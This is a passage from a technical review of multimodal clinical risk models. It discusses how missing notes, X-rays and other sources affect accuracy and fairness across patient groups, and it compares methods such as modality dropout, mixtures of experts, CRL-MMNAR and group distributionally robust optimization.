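Patients with complete records may also be unrepresentative. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated cases. Each case had two binary inputs, and in one version the outcome occurred only when both were 1. The second input was more likely to be missing for one value of the first. In the full data, the two inputs were about equally useful, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.84. Among complete cases, the AUROCs were 0.66 and 0.93, so a developer using only those cases would have greatly overestimated the value of the second input.

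The correction weights each complete case by 1 divided by its estimated probability of being complete, so a patient with an estimated probability of one quarter counts as four patients. This brought the estimates back to 0.83 and 0.85.

The correction works only if sources are missing at random and every kind of patient has some chance of a complete record, so it cannot help with a group that never has notes. It also estimates how the model would perform if every patient had every source. A hospital where notes will often be missing needs the model's sensitivity under each pattern of available sources, weighted by how common that pattern is among its own patients.

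### Robustness and fairness in emergency care

*Multimodal Clinical Benchmark for Emergency Care (MC-BEC)* (Chen, Kansal and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, tested fairness and robustness to missing sources separately. It used data from 102,731 emergency visits at Stanford. The inputs included tables, continuous monitoring, waveforms and radiology reports, which were the only free text. One tree-based model predicted whether patients would be admitted, whether they would return within 3, 7 or 14 days, and whether initially normal vital signs would become abnormal within 60, 90 or 120 minutes.

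The researchers tested robustness by removing one source at a time from the test data. Without radiology reports, AUPRC fell from 0.82 to 0.80 for admission and from 0.10 to 0.07 for a return within three days, though the confidence intervals for return overlap. Without continuous monitoring, AUPRC for abnormal vital signs within 60 minutes fell from 0.25 to 0.14.

The fairness test compared sensitivity between groups with every source available. The model flagged 94% of men and 85% of women whose vital signs became abnormal within 120 minutes. For a return within three days, sensitivity ranged from 63% for white patients to 82% for Black patients. The benchmark reports the average difference between all pairs of racial groups, which is 11 percentage points for this outcome.

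Some of these estimates come from very few patients. The test set had 10,058 visits, and Black patients made up about 6% of the full dataset. If they went home and returned at the average rates, the 82% figure is based on about 20 returns.

Chen and colleagues found that removing the monitoring data nearly halved AUPRC for one outcome, but they did not compare groups with a source removed. Their results therefore do not show whether this loss would harm women more than men. Yu and colleagues found that their models performed worse for Hispanic patients when predicting death and for Asian patients when predicting length of stay, but they also studied these differences separately from missing sources.

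### Hiding sources at random

*The Multimodal Paradox* (Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues, 2025) combined the two tests. The researchers used two emergency datasets derived from MIMIC, one to predict hospital admission and the other to predict the need for intensive care within 24 hours. Software converted every input into text, including X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs), so clinicians wrote none of the text. The researchers then hid sources at random during testing, with the same probability for every patient.

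Performance fell in both datasets, even with only one or two sources missing. The study's two fairness measures also fell. These were sensitivity and demographic parity, which here means the share of each group that the model flags. The researchers report both measures for each group, not as differences between groups. The lower values therefore mean that the model flagged fewer patients and missed more of those with the outcome, but not necessarily that the gap between groups grew.

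Random masking also cannot reproduce the gap in the invented example. If an evaluator hides notes from a share *r* of patients in every group, and all of them had notes originally, then:

gap = (1 − *r*) × gap with notes + *r* × gap without notes

Notes are equally available in every group, so their availability doesn't contribute to the gap. The gap changes only if the difference in the model's sensitivity between groups depends on whether notes are present.

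The study's results for models trained on single sources suggest that a missing source can lead to a gap between groups. In predicting intensive care, a model using only vital signs had a sensitivity of 69.4% for white patients and 56.5% for non-white patients, a gap of 12.9 points. A model using only ECGs had a gap of 2.2 points, but it detected no more than about a tenth of cases in either group. If a combined model lost other sources and had to rely on vital signs, its gap might grow.

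Demographic parity is a poor measure here because it compares the share of patients flagged in each group without considering who has the outcome. The vital-signs model flagged 45% of white patients and 30% of non-white patients, which could be appropriate if their need for intensive care differed by that much. A useless model can also satisfy demographic parity. In the admissions dataset, the model that used only X-rays had an AUROC of 0.513, barely better than chance, but it flagged almost everyone, so both the share flagged and sensitivity were nearly identical across racial groups.

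The study is also small, with only 3,689 images used to adapt the model that described X-rays. The researchers report the single-source results without confidence intervals or the number of patients in each racial group, and both datasets come from the same Boston hospital.

### Hiding sources from particular groups

There is very little direct evidence on how missing notes affect gaps between groups in models that combine tables and notes. A direct test would be to hide notes more often in one group and compare each group's sensitivity before and after.

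In *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) hid medication records, laboratory results, notes and vital signs in MIMIC-IV data at rates that depended on age and severity of illness. The initial rate for notes was 18% for patients under 40 with milder illness and 5% for patients over 65 with severe illness.

For the comparison between groups, the researchers increased the overall share of removed data from 8.7% to 30%. If every removal rate rose in proportion, this would hide about 60% of the notes of young patients with milder illness and nearly all their laboratory results and vital signs. Two existing models, GRAPE and MUSE, generally had lower AUROCs in the groups with more missing data. Adding the researchers' training method raised AUROC in every group.

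This is consistent with missing sources creating gaps, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of notes, because the researchers hid four sources at once. Age and severity affect how hard it is to predict death, even from complete records. The published comparison between groups covers only data with sources hidden, so some of the differences may also exist in complete records.

Groups can differ in AUROC even when a model ranks patients perfectly among those with notes and among those without, because AUROC also compares patients with notes to patients without them. Such a model might give patients without notes risks so low that those who die rank below survivors with notes. If 90% of a group's patients have notes, regardless of outcome, the group's AUROC is then 0.91. If 60% have notes, it is 0.76.

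*Handling Incomplete Multimodal Data in ASD Diagnosis* (Prity, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) tested an autism model with one source missing for only one group, though it did not use hospital records. The model combined brain scans with behavioral data from 1,812 males and 401 females. With both sources, AUROC was 0.891 for males and 0.858 for females. The researchers then hid the scans of all females and had the model reconstruct them from the behavioral data. Overall AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.821, but they did not report results by sex for this test, so the effect on the gap is unknown.

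Oddly, hiding every participant's scans reduced AUROC less, to 0.834. As in the ranking example, this could be because the other test compared people with real scans to people with reconstructed ones. But Prity and colleagues list 1,812 people for the test that hid females' scans, exactly the number of males in the study. It is unclear whether that test included any females, so the result is weak evidence even for autism.

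Research on missing values in individual table fields is more developed. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) examined how patterns of missing values can differ between patient groups, and how the method used to fill them in can affect the gaps between those groups. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (2023) found that filling in missing values before training a model to be fair can make it perform significantly worse than training it directly on the incomplete data. These results may not apply to missing notes, which are harder to fill in than single values.

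## Training models to work with incomplete records

Developers can train a model to handle missing sources. Most methods work around the gaps in a patient's record. Some also use which sources are missing as evidence about the patient, but this makes predictions more accurate only as long as the hospital keeps recording data in the same way.

### A separate model for each availability pattern

The simplest method is to train one model for each pattern of available sources. The software then checks which sources a patient has and runs the matching model. With K sources there are up to 2^K − 1 patterns, not counting the one with no data at all, so three sources need up to 7 models and four need up to 15. If every patient has tables, the maximum falls to 2^(K − 1), so tables, notes and X-rays need at most four models.

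Some of these models will have very little training data. Wang and Yang's published counts imply that 11,636 admissions had tables, notes and X-rays, 12,160 had tables and notes, 6,711 had only tables, and 581 had tables and an X-ray but no notes. If 80% of the data were used for training, the model for that last group would learn from about 465 admissions. The developer could instead train it on all 12,217 admissions with tables and an X-ray, ignoring any notes. But the model would learn the average risk of patients with and without notes, and would miss anything that the absence of notes indicates about risk.

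A patient's estimated risk can also jump when the first note arrives, even if the note contains nothing new, because the system switches to a different model.

*Resilient Vision-Tabular Multimodal Learning under Modality Missingness* (Caruso, Guarrasi and Soda, 2026) compared this kind of switching with a single model that skipped missing sources in its attention layers. The task was to identify 14 findings from 62,071 pairs of chest X-rays and clinical tables, without notes. The researchers randomly hid sources from the single model during training. It was more accurate than switching, which was more stable than filling gaps with zeros. One reason the single model did better is that the switching system trained its combined model only on patients with both sources, which left just a quarter of the training patients when 75% lacked one.

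### Hiding sources at random

Random hiding, also called modality dropout, trains a model on incomplete records. For each training example, the software randomly hides one or more sources or leaves them all visible. The model predicts the outcome from the visible sources, and the software adjusts the model's weights as usual.

In *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) randomly hid data sources while training a model to predict death within 48 hours. They used HAIM-MIMIC-MM, a Boston dataset with tables, time series, X-rays and clinical text. During training they hid no sources half of the time, one source 20% of the time, two sources 20% and three sources 10%. On validation data, random hiding raised AUROC from 0.786 to 0.812, averaged over all 14 ways of hiding one, two or three of the four sources. AUROC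 with complete records did not fall.

They also trained the model to bring its prediction from an incomplete record close to its prediction from the same patient's complete record. The squared difference is smallest when the model predicts the average of the complete-record predictions for patients with the same available data. In the earlier invented example, a patient with a table score of 1 and no notes would get a risk of 0.21, compared with 0.14 from filling in zeros.

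However, 0.21 is correct only if notes are missing at random, which is the situation that random hiding trains the model for. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have no notes and 6 of them (30%) die, while 8 of the other 80 die. If the software hides the notes of half of the other 80, 60 patients appear to have no notes, and 10 of them die. The model learns a death rate of 17%, which is too low for the patients whose notes are really missing, but it depends less on the hospital's reasons for not writing notes.

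The proportion of data hidden during training also matters. Yang and colleagues tried rates from 10% to 90% and found that a moderate-to-high rate worked best. If the rate is too low, the model trains on few incomplete records, and if it is too high, few records keep enough data for the model to learn how the sources relate.

### Reconstructing the missing source

Other methods estimate what the missing source would have contained, usually as an embedding rather than as readable text. RedCore predicts it from the patient's other sources. M3Care (2022) looks for similar patients who have the source. The M3Care version that Palo and colleagues built for HAIM-MIMIC-MM stores up to 2,048 training examples, finds the eight most similar to the new patient using the available sources, and averages their embeddings, giving more weight to closer matches.

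Reconstructing a missing data source can help by giving the model's later layers an input similar to the ones they were trained on. The reconstruction cannot add information about the patient, because the software computes it entirely from data it already has.

Even a very good reconstruction can lead to a wrong risk estimate. In the invented example, the best guess for a missing note score is the average, zero, so inserting it has the same effect as zero-filling. The reconstruction is also trained on patients who have notes, so the predicted risk will be too low if patients without notes are sicker than their tables suggest.

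HealthPoint, the new model from Li and colleagues, reconstructs missing data using both the patient's other sources and similar patients. It then produces several predictions, some from single sources and some from combinations, and outputs the most confident one. This limits the damage from a poor reconstruction. However, confidence here means distance from 50%, so if one part of the model predicts a 3% risk and another predicts 40%, HealthPoint outputs 3%. For a rare outcome such as death, this rule could favor predictions of low risk.

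### Separating shared and source-specific information

DrFuse (2024) splits each source into two parts. The shared part holds what the sources have in common, such as low blood pressure recorded in both the table and a note. The specific part holds what only one source contains, such as a doctor's suspicion about the cause.

Each source's encoder produces two parts, one shared across sources and one specific to that source. During training, one penalty pulls the shared parts of a patient's sources together, and another keeps each specific part different from the shared one. Attention then weights the parts for the final prediction. If the notes are missing, the model can still get the shared part from the tables, and it leaves out the part specific to notes.

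The method works best when the sources overlap. If most of the useful information in the notes is found only there, the shared part recovers little of it. The first penalty can also obscure real disagreements between sources, for example when a note describes a patient as stable but the latest measurements do not support that.

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much weight each one gets for a given patient. Flex-MoE, from 2024, takes into account which sources are available when setting these weights, and it keeps a bank of learned stand-ins for missing sources. In the HAIM-MIMIC-MM version by Palo and colleagues, the router selects two of eight experts for each patient.

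MoE-Health, by Wang and Yang, has one expert for each combination of available sources in the training data. Each expert first trains only on patients with its combination. The whole system then trains together, with a learned "absent" embedding in place of each missing source. For a new patient, the router scores all the experts, keeps the top two and averages their predictions, weighted by score. The second expert matters most for rare combinations, because it lets the prediction draw on patients with other combinations.

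The training includes a penalty that discourages the router from using some experts much more than others. This may work against the design, because the patterns vary widely in how common they are. If the penalty is strong, the router will send patients to experts that specialize in other patterns.

MoE-Health had an AUROC of 0.818 for predicting death in hospital, compared with 0.806 for the next best model. Replacing the learned "absent" embeddings with zeros reduced it to 0.788, and replacing the specialized experts with generic ones reduced it to 0.735. Wang and Yang conclude that specialization matters most. But 0.735 is well below even the 0.790 of their early fusion baseline, so the generic version may have trained badly. They did not test Flex-MoE or DrFuse, and two of the methods they did test were designed for complete records.

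### Prompts for each pattern

The method Yang and colleagues published in August 2026 uses four kinds of prompt. Each is a set of learned numbers that the software adds to the model's internal data, not a text instruction. If a patient has notes but no tables, the model uses the notes and a generative prompt to create the stand-in described earlier for the tables. Signal prompts mark the notes as real and the stand-in as generated. After the two streams exchange information through attention, a type prompt adds the overall pattern, "tables missing", to both. A temporal prompt for that pattern then determines how much weight each hour receives.

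In the notes-only test on MIMIC-III, the prompts together raised AUPRC from 0.538 to 0.585. Without the generative prompt, which creates a stand-in for the missing tables, the model still reached 0.560. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from the other prompts, which only help the model process the notes.

When both sources were available in MIMIC-IV, Yang and colleagues' model with prompts had a lower AUPRC than the model they had built on (0.559 compared with 0.577), although its F1 was higher. They trained for one kind of gap at a time and, in tests with a missing source, compared their model only with single-source models. Each additional source would double the number of patterns of missing sources, and there would be few patients from whom to learn prompts for the rarest patterns.

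### Weighting sources by reliability

Palo and colleagues' own method, published in October 2026, represents each source as an estimate with a variance. The software combines the estimates, giving more weight to those with a lower variance, and leaves out missing sources. It also calculates a reliability weight *r* between 0 and 1 for each source. If *μ* is a source's estimate and *c* is 1 divided by its variance, the combined estimate is:

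*μ*_combined = Σ *r*·*c*·*μ* / (1 + Σ *r*·*c*)

The 1 in the denominator reflects an initial assumption that the estimate is zero. Suppose the tables give *μ* = 0.5 with *c* = 2 and *r* = 0.9, and the notes give *μ* = 2 with *c* = 4 and *r* = 0.5. The combined estimate is (0.9 + 4) / (1 + 1.8 + 2) = 1.02. Without the notes, it falls to 0.9 / 2.8 = 0.32, and its variance rises from 0.21 to 0.36. The real model does this for 32 numbers at once. The final network receives only the combined estimates, not their variances, so the added uncertainty does not directly affect the predicted risk.

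The method had an average AUROC of 0.798 on HAIM-MIMIC-MM with sources hidden, compared with 0.783 for Flex-MoE. Flex-MoE had the higher AUPRC (0.170 vs. 0.161), and AUPRC may matter more here because only 2.7% of the observations end in death.

Although the method is named for its reliability weights, adding them to random hiding left AUROC almost unchanged (0.812 and 0.810 on validation data). The weights helped only when combined with training that pulls predictions from incomplete records toward those from complete records. This combination raised AUROC from 0.810 to 0.825.

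The weights also did not consistently fall when data was damaged. When the researchers replaced laboratory values with random numbers, the average weight for that source fell from 0.37 to 0.11, as it should. But when they masked half of the text features and added noise, the weight for text rose slightly, from 0.888 to 0.892. One reason is that the formula uses only the product of *r* and *c*. A source with *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 4 has the same influence as one with *r* = 1 and *c* = 2, so nothing in training keeps reliability separate from variance.

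### Balancing the sources during training

The methods described so far change how a model handles missing data. InfoReg and AUG are instead designed to prevent source imbalance, so that each encoder is useful when the others have no input.

InfoReg slows learning from the richer source early in training by making smaller adjustments to that source's encoder. The prediction error therefore stays large for longer, and the other encoder learns more from that error.

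AUG gives the weaker source extra training. Li and colleagues use a related technique in HealthPoint, training each source's encoder on the error of a prediction made from that source alone. If the prediction from the notes is a 0.5 risk of death for a patient who died, the note encoder is trained on an error of 0.5, however accurate the prediction from the tables is.

Both approaches assume that the weaker source contains useful information that the model has not yet learned. If it contains little, extra training can make its encoder fit noise, and slowing the other encoder can leave the better source underused. Balancing also does not specify what the model should use in place of a missing source.

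### How the older methods rank

AUROC and AUPRC depend on the patients, the outcome and the amount of missing data, so these methods cannot be ranked by comparing results from different studies. The table below gives results from three studies that each tested several methods on the same patients. Only numbers within a column are comparable.

| Method | Death, MIMIC-III (AUPRC) | Death within 48 hours, HAIM-MIMIC-MM (AUROC) | Readmission, MIMIC-IV (AUROC) |
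|---|---|---|---|
| No special method for missing sources | 0.672 | 0.754 | 0.706 |
| Random hiding | – | 0.775 | – |
| M3Care (2022) | 0.634 | – | 0.697 |
| MUSE (2024) | 0.659 | – | 0.702 |
| DrFuse (2024) | 0.627 | 0.753 | 0.735 |
| Flex-MoE (2024) | – | 0.783 | – |
| The study's own new method | 0.686 | 0.798 | 0.773 |

The first column comes from Li and colleagues, whose training data had 56% of patients lacking time series or notes and half of the outcome labels hidden. The second comes from Palo and colleagues and averages results over the 14 ways of hiding sources. The third comes from Liang and colleagues, whose patients had naturally incomplete records. The third column includes MUSE+, a version of MUSE, which represents patients and their sources as a network of linked points.

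The older methods often did no better than models with no special way of handling missing sources. M3Care and MUSE scored lower than such a model in the first and third columns. DrFuse scored lower in the first column, about the same in the second and higher in the third. Palo and colleagues also tested M3Care and MUSE on a dataset of X-rays, ECGs and laboratory results, and both had lower AUROCs than early fusion whichever sources were missing. A method's ranking can also depend on the measure. For readmission, M3Care had one of the lowest AUROCs among the 13 existing methods that Liang and colleagues tested, but the highest AUPRC.

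The new method came first in every study, as usually happens when researchers test their own work. The researchers also had to adapt the older methods to new data, which can make those methods perform worse. Palo and colleagues, for example, did not reproduce the part of DrFuse's training that removes X-rays. Some of the differences also shrink under other conditions. When Li and colleagues restored all the outcome labels, HealthPoint's lead in AUPRC over the best model without a special method fell from 0.014 to 0.006.

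None of the three studies tested InfoReg or AUG, so the evidence for those two still comes from tables and X-rays. Li and colleagues also reported results for MIMIC-IV, but those models predicted death in hospital from discharge summaries, which reveal the outcome.

### How CRL-MMNAR uses the availability pattern

CRL-MMNAR, the new method of Liang and colleagues, is the most explicit attempt to learn from the pattern itself. The name stands for causal representation learning with modalities missing not at random. It predicts readmission within 30 days, an ICU stay within 90 days and death within 90 days of discharge, from tables, discharge summaries, radiology reports and chest X-rays. It works in five steps:

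1. A separate model for each source predicts the outcomes. For example, many small decision trees process 2,965 table features, and a language model processes the discharge summary. The software converts each model's log-odds into an embedding of 16 numbers.
2. A small network turns the availability pattern δ into another embedding, *z*. During training it must also be possible to recover the pattern from *z*, so that the information is not lost.
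3. A gate for each source uses *z* to calculate weights between 0 and 1, which scale that source's embedding. The gate can therefore give a radiology report more influence when there is no discharge summary. Missing sources get a weight of zero.
4. Attention combines the scaled embeddings into one representation of the patient, from which the model predicts all three outcomes.
5. After training, the software corrects the predictions for each pattern by that pattern's average error.

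During training, the software also hides an available source, recalculates *z* and the patient's representation without it, and has the model reconstruct the hidden source's embedding. The penalty is 2 − 2cos(θ), where θ is the angle between the real and reconstructed embeddings, so it ranges from 0 when they point in the same direction to 4 when they point in opposite directions. This encourages the model to keep information that the sources share, but it does not recover the text of a missing summary, because the embedding contains only what the first step predicted from that summary.

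The correction in the last step is the average residual:

*τ*(δ) = average of (*y* − *p*) over validation patients with pattern δ

Here *p* is the predicted risk and *y* is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if not. In Liang and colleagues' invented example, the model underestimates readmission risk by an average of 8 percentage points for patients who have only tabular data. If the model predicts a 30% risk for a new patient in this group, the corrected risk is therefore 38%. The software applies a correction only if it exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose this threshold by estimating corrections on one half of the validation patients and testing them on the other half. A final step recalibrates the risks if this improves the Brier score.

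The threshold does not screen out corrections caused by chance when a pattern of missing data is rare. Only 69 of the 20,000 patients had tables, a radiology report and an X-ray but no summary, so about 8 would be among the 2,400 validation patients. With so few patients, chance alone would typically shift the average residual for readmission by about 11 points. Small groups therefore produce some of the largest corrections, which are the most likely to pass the threshold. It would be safer to shrink every correction toward zero, with more shrinkage for smaller groups.

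### What CRL-MMNAR gained

On 4,000 test patients, CRL-MMNAR had an AUROC of 0.773 for readmission, compared with 0.741 for COM, the best of the 13 existing methods. For ICU admission, its AUROC was 0.868, compared with 0.845 for DrFuse, and AUPRC rose from 0.228 to 0.320. For death, AUROC rose only from 0.950 to 0.957. The confidence intervals overlap in all three cases, but the differences are more convincing than the overlap suggests because all the methods were tested on the same patients. CRL-MMNAR also averages three separately trained versions of its fusion network, which may account for part of the gain.

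The researchers added the components one at a time to a model that simply joined the sources:

| Version | Readmission, AUROC | ICU admission, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sources joined together | 0.706 | 0.788 |
| With pattern embedding, gates and attention | 0.735 | 0.823 |
| With reconstruction | 0.758 | 0.849 |
| With correction by pattern | 0.773 | 0.868 |

The gain in the last row comes entirely from the availability pattern. The correction adds the same number to the risk of everyone with a given pattern, which does not change their order, and recalibration normally preserves the order too. AUROC can improve only because the correction shifts patients with one pattern relative to patients with another. The size of the gain is surprising, since the model had already received the pattern as an input and should have left only small average errors within each pattern. The gain in the second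 row is harder to attribute, because that version also changed how the model combines the sources.

The results by pattern vary widely:

| Available sources | Test patients | Readmission, AUROC | ICU admission, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables only | 928 | 0.723 | 0.769 |
| Tables and radiology report | 466 | 0.820 | 0.885 |
| Tables and discharge summary | 499 | 0.665 | 0.788 |
| Tables, discharge summary and radiology report | 1,836 | 0.809 | 0.885 |
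| All four | 254 | 0.822 | 0.895 |

Readmission was harder to predict for patients with tables and a summary than for those with tables alone. The two groups contain different patients, so this does not show that summaries are harmful. Some of the figures are also imprecise because they depend on few events. At the rates in the full cohort, only about 9 of the 466 patients with tables and a radiology report would have entered an ICU.

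Liang and colleagues did not publish these results for the other methods, so the overall gains do not show whether CRL-MMNAR helped patients with missing sources or mainly those with nearly complete records.

### Whether the pattern is a treatment

Liang and colleagues treat the availability pattern as a treatment and the average residual as the part of its effect that the model has not yet captured. But the residual measures the model's error, not the effect of care. If X-rays lead to treatment that prevents many readmissions, and the model predicts the right risk for every kind of record, the average residual is zero for every pattern even though X-rays have a large effect. If X-rays have no effect, but doctors order them for patients who look ill in ways that no data source records, the model will underestimate these patients' risk and the residual will be positive. Interpreting that residual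 as a treatment effect would wrongly suggest that X-rays cause readmissions.

The researchers' own causal diagram includes this problem, because an unobserved state of health influences both the pattern and the outcome. The pattern also includes things other than care, such as the years the image collection covers. Because the study includes summaries written up to a day after discharge, part of the "treatment" can come after a readmission.

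None of this makes the predictions less accurate on the test patients. The correction is a reasonable way to recalibrate risks by pattern, even without a causal interpretation. That interpretation does harm only if someone uses it to decide which tests to order.

### When recording habits change

A model that learns from the pattern depends on the hospital's habits. If the pattern is unrelated to a patient's other data once the outcome is known, it changes the predicted risk as follows:

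log-odds with the pattern = log-odds without it + ln[P(δ | outcome) / P(δ | no outcome)]

The last term depends on how often staff record a source for patients who later have the outcome and for those who do not. A new policy can change it suddenly, even if patients' health stays the same.

The radiology reports in Jandoubi and Akhloufi's study show how large the effect could be. Their figures imply that about 17% of the patients who deteriorated had a report by hour 24, compared with 51% of the others. The ratio of these two rates is 0.34, so if other data put a patient's risk at 50%, the existence of a report would lower that estimate to 26%.

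Suppose the hospital then starts scanning every patient on arrival and finalizes all reports within a day. Everyone now has a report, so having one is no longer related to risk. This patient's risk should stay at 50%, but the model would still output 26%. A model that used only the existence of a report would give every patient a risk of 16%, although 36% of them deteriorate, and its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

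A standard test would not reveal this weakness, because the test patients come from the same hospital and period as the training patients. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that changes in missingness between hospitals could affect their model and leave this for future work. Their eICU results cover 208 hospitals, but the models were trained on eICU data, so the results do not show how a model trained in Boston would perform elsewhere.

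### The case for and against using missingness as a predictor

The main argument for using missingness is accuracy. When data are missing not at random, the best possible prediction depends on the pattern of missing values, and a model that ignores this pattern will be wrong on average for some groups of patients. The pattern is also always available without extra data collection, and it can capture a clinician's judgment that appears nowhere else in the record.

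Removing the pattern of missing data from a model's inputs may not remove its influence. A model can detect missing notes from a block of zeros, or infer how closely staff were watching a patient from the number of measurements, which CRL-MMNAR includes in its table features. An explicit correction lets a hospital see at least part of this dependence. In CRL-MMNAR, the correction is one number per pattern and outcome, which staff could inspect, update or set to zero without retraining the model.

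Besides losing accuracy when recording habits change, a model can change a patient's predicted risk just because something was recorded, regardless of what the record says. In Liang and colleagues' example, a patient with only tables gets 8 extra percentage points of predicted risk. When a radiology report arrives, the patient moves to another pattern of available data and loses those points before the model uses the report's contents. The model's alerts can also make its predictions less reliable if they lead doctors to order more X-rays, because having an X-ray then no longer indicates the same risk as it did in the training data. And when records are missing because a patient has poor access to care, the model can predict a lower risk for that reason.

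These objections apply to using the pattern of missing data as evidence of illness. They are much weaker when a model uses the pattern only to decide how to process the sources it has, which is necessary even when data are missing completely at random. For example, prompts that encode the pattern improved AUPRC in Yang and colleagues' notes-only test, even though every patient had the same pattern and it could not help distinguish those who died from those who survived.

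A model that will move between hospitals is therefore safer if it uses the pattern of missing data to decide how to process each record, is trained with data hidden at random, and leaves out corrections based on each pattern's outcome rate. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients has a better case for including these corrections, if it re-estimates them regularly. They will still lag behind any change in practice, because the hospital must wait 30 days to learn who was readmitted and 90 days to learn who entered an ICU or died.

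## Narrowing gaps between patient groups

A developer can try to narrow a gap between groups by changing the training data, the training objective or the outputs of the finished model. *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling* (2025) calls these approaches pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. On health records, few methods of any of the three types have reliably beaten ordinary training, and some narrow a gap mainly by making predictions worse for the better-served group.

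### Collecting and reweighting data

Tan and colleagues found that adding patients from other hospitals, or from other types of admission within MIMIC-IV, had unpredictable effects. For example, adding emergency admissions to a mortality model for urgent admissions raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points for white patients and lowered it by 4.2 points for Black patients. However, the urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients, so the drop amounts to less than one additional wrong prediction.

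Reweighting uses the existing data but gives some patients more influence. With *N* patients in *K* groups, a common choice is to weight each patient in group *g* by *N* / (*K* · *n*_g), where *n*_g is the size of the group, so that all groups have the same total weight. In the FAME cohort of 33,721 ICU patients in five ethnic groups, each of the 670 Asian patients would get a weight of 10.1 and each of the 23,887 white patients a weight of 0.28, so one Asian patient would count as much as 36 white patients. The Asian group would have a fifth of the total weight but probably contain fewer than 70 deaths, few enough for a large model to memorize. Balanced sampling, which draws equally from every group during training, has the same weakness.

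### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all patients. The loss for one patient is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Let *p*_g be group *g*'s share of the patients and *L*_g(θ) its average loss when the model has weights θ. Ordinary training solves:

min over θ of Σ *p*_g · *L*_g(θ)

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the actual shares with the least favorable ones:

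min over θ of [max over λ of Σ λ_g · *L*_g(θ)]

The group weights λ_g cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the model minimizes the loss of the worst-off group.

In practice, the software shifts the weights gradually. At each update it multiplies λ_g by exp(γ · *L*_g), where γ sets the speed, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3 and 0.5. With γ = 1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.55 after one update, and 0.12 and 0.88 after ten if the losses stay the same. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports that in small datasets the weight can concentrate on a single difficult group, and adds a penalty that makes the weights more equal. One group in that study, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had only five training samples.

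A model can have a high loss for a group without serving that group badly. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used Stanford records in which 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that gave all patients the average risk for their age group would have a loss of 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older one. Group DRO would concentrate on the older patients simply because more of them die.

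Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, instead minimize the worst excess loss:

min over θ of [max over λ of Σ λ_g · (*L*_g(θ) − *L*_g*)]

Here *L*_g* is the lowest loss the model could achieve for that group. If younger patients have a loss of 0.06 and could reach 0.03, while older patients have a loss of 0.17 and could reach 0.16, training concentrates on the younger patients, whose loss can fall further.

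The lowest achievable loss is unknown, so the researchers estimate it by training models on each group separately and subtracting a margin for uncertainty. This works poorly for small groups. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, subtracting the margin lowered the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, so the model seemed to have far more room to improve there than it probably did.

The excess-loss criterion also favors groups with more to gain. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) gives an example from North Dakota data, where information about education reduced prediction error about three times as much for women as for men. Minimizing the worst excess loss gave women 58% of their possible improvement and left men worse off than under the baseline.

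### Worst-group training compared with ordinary training

In 2021, Pfohl and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO, balanced sampling, separate models for each group, and choosing the model version with the best worst-group result. Their study covered 212,140 patients at Stanford, 21,139 in MIMIC-III and 30,680 in eICU, with groups defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. The models used structured data to predict death in hospital and, at Stanford, long stays and readmission.

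With few exceptions, no method beat ordinary training for any group. In the Stanford mortality model, balanced sampling cut the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to 0.0030, and separate models improved calibration for patients under 45. The only benefit of group DRO was slightly better calibration for the oldest patients. When patients were grouped by age, it made predictions worse for some younger patients, with the smallest decline in a version that corrected for differences in death rates. With so many comparisons, chance alone could produce a few improvements. The researchers suggest collecting data on more patients or more informative data instead, though they note these methods might help more with small datasets or very unequal groups.

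Newer tests are slightly more favorable, but they group patients by hospital or by which data are available, not by demographics. Konti and colleagues trained models on the features that all groups shared, with and without group DRO. For predicting cardiovascular disease in a US health survey, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 65.0% to 66.5%. Across four heart hospitals, it raised worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 65.9%. The published gaps imply that accuracy in the best group also rose in the survey, from 70.9% to 72.3%, and stayed at 77.3% in the hospitals.

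*REMIND* (Wu, Shuai and Shen, 2026) tested worst-group training on models that predicted death from diagnosis codes, clinical text, and laboratory values and vital signs in MIMIC-IV. Each group had a different combination of these data sources available. The table shows accuracy for some of the groups.

| Available sources | Plain transformer | Reweighting | Group DRO | REMIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
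| Codes only | 89.3% | 86.9% | 85.2% | 90.8% |
| Text only | 80.1% | 76.3% | 77.7% | 78.5% |
| Laboratory values and vital signs only | 67.8% | 61.5% | 64.8% | 76.4% |
| All three | 84.4% | 86.9% | 87.6% | 88.0% |
| All patients | 83.0% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 86.1% |

Group DRO raised overall accuracy but lowered it for all three single-source patterns, which were rare and should have benefited most. The comparison is inexact because the researchers added group DRO and reweighting to a mixture of experts instead of the plain transformer. But FuseMoE, a mixture of experts without group DRO, was also more accurate than group DRO on all three patterns.

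REMIND combines group DRO with a router that learns an adjustment for each pattern. In a separate test on breast images, removing group DRO lowered overall accuracy only from 80.7% to 80.5%, while removing the adjustments lowered it to 80.0%. The gains on hospital records may therefore come more from the router than from group DRO. Accuracy is also a weak measure for an uncommon outcome such as death.

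### Penalizing differences in error

Another approach adds a penalty for unequal performance:

total loss = prediction loss + *c* · gap

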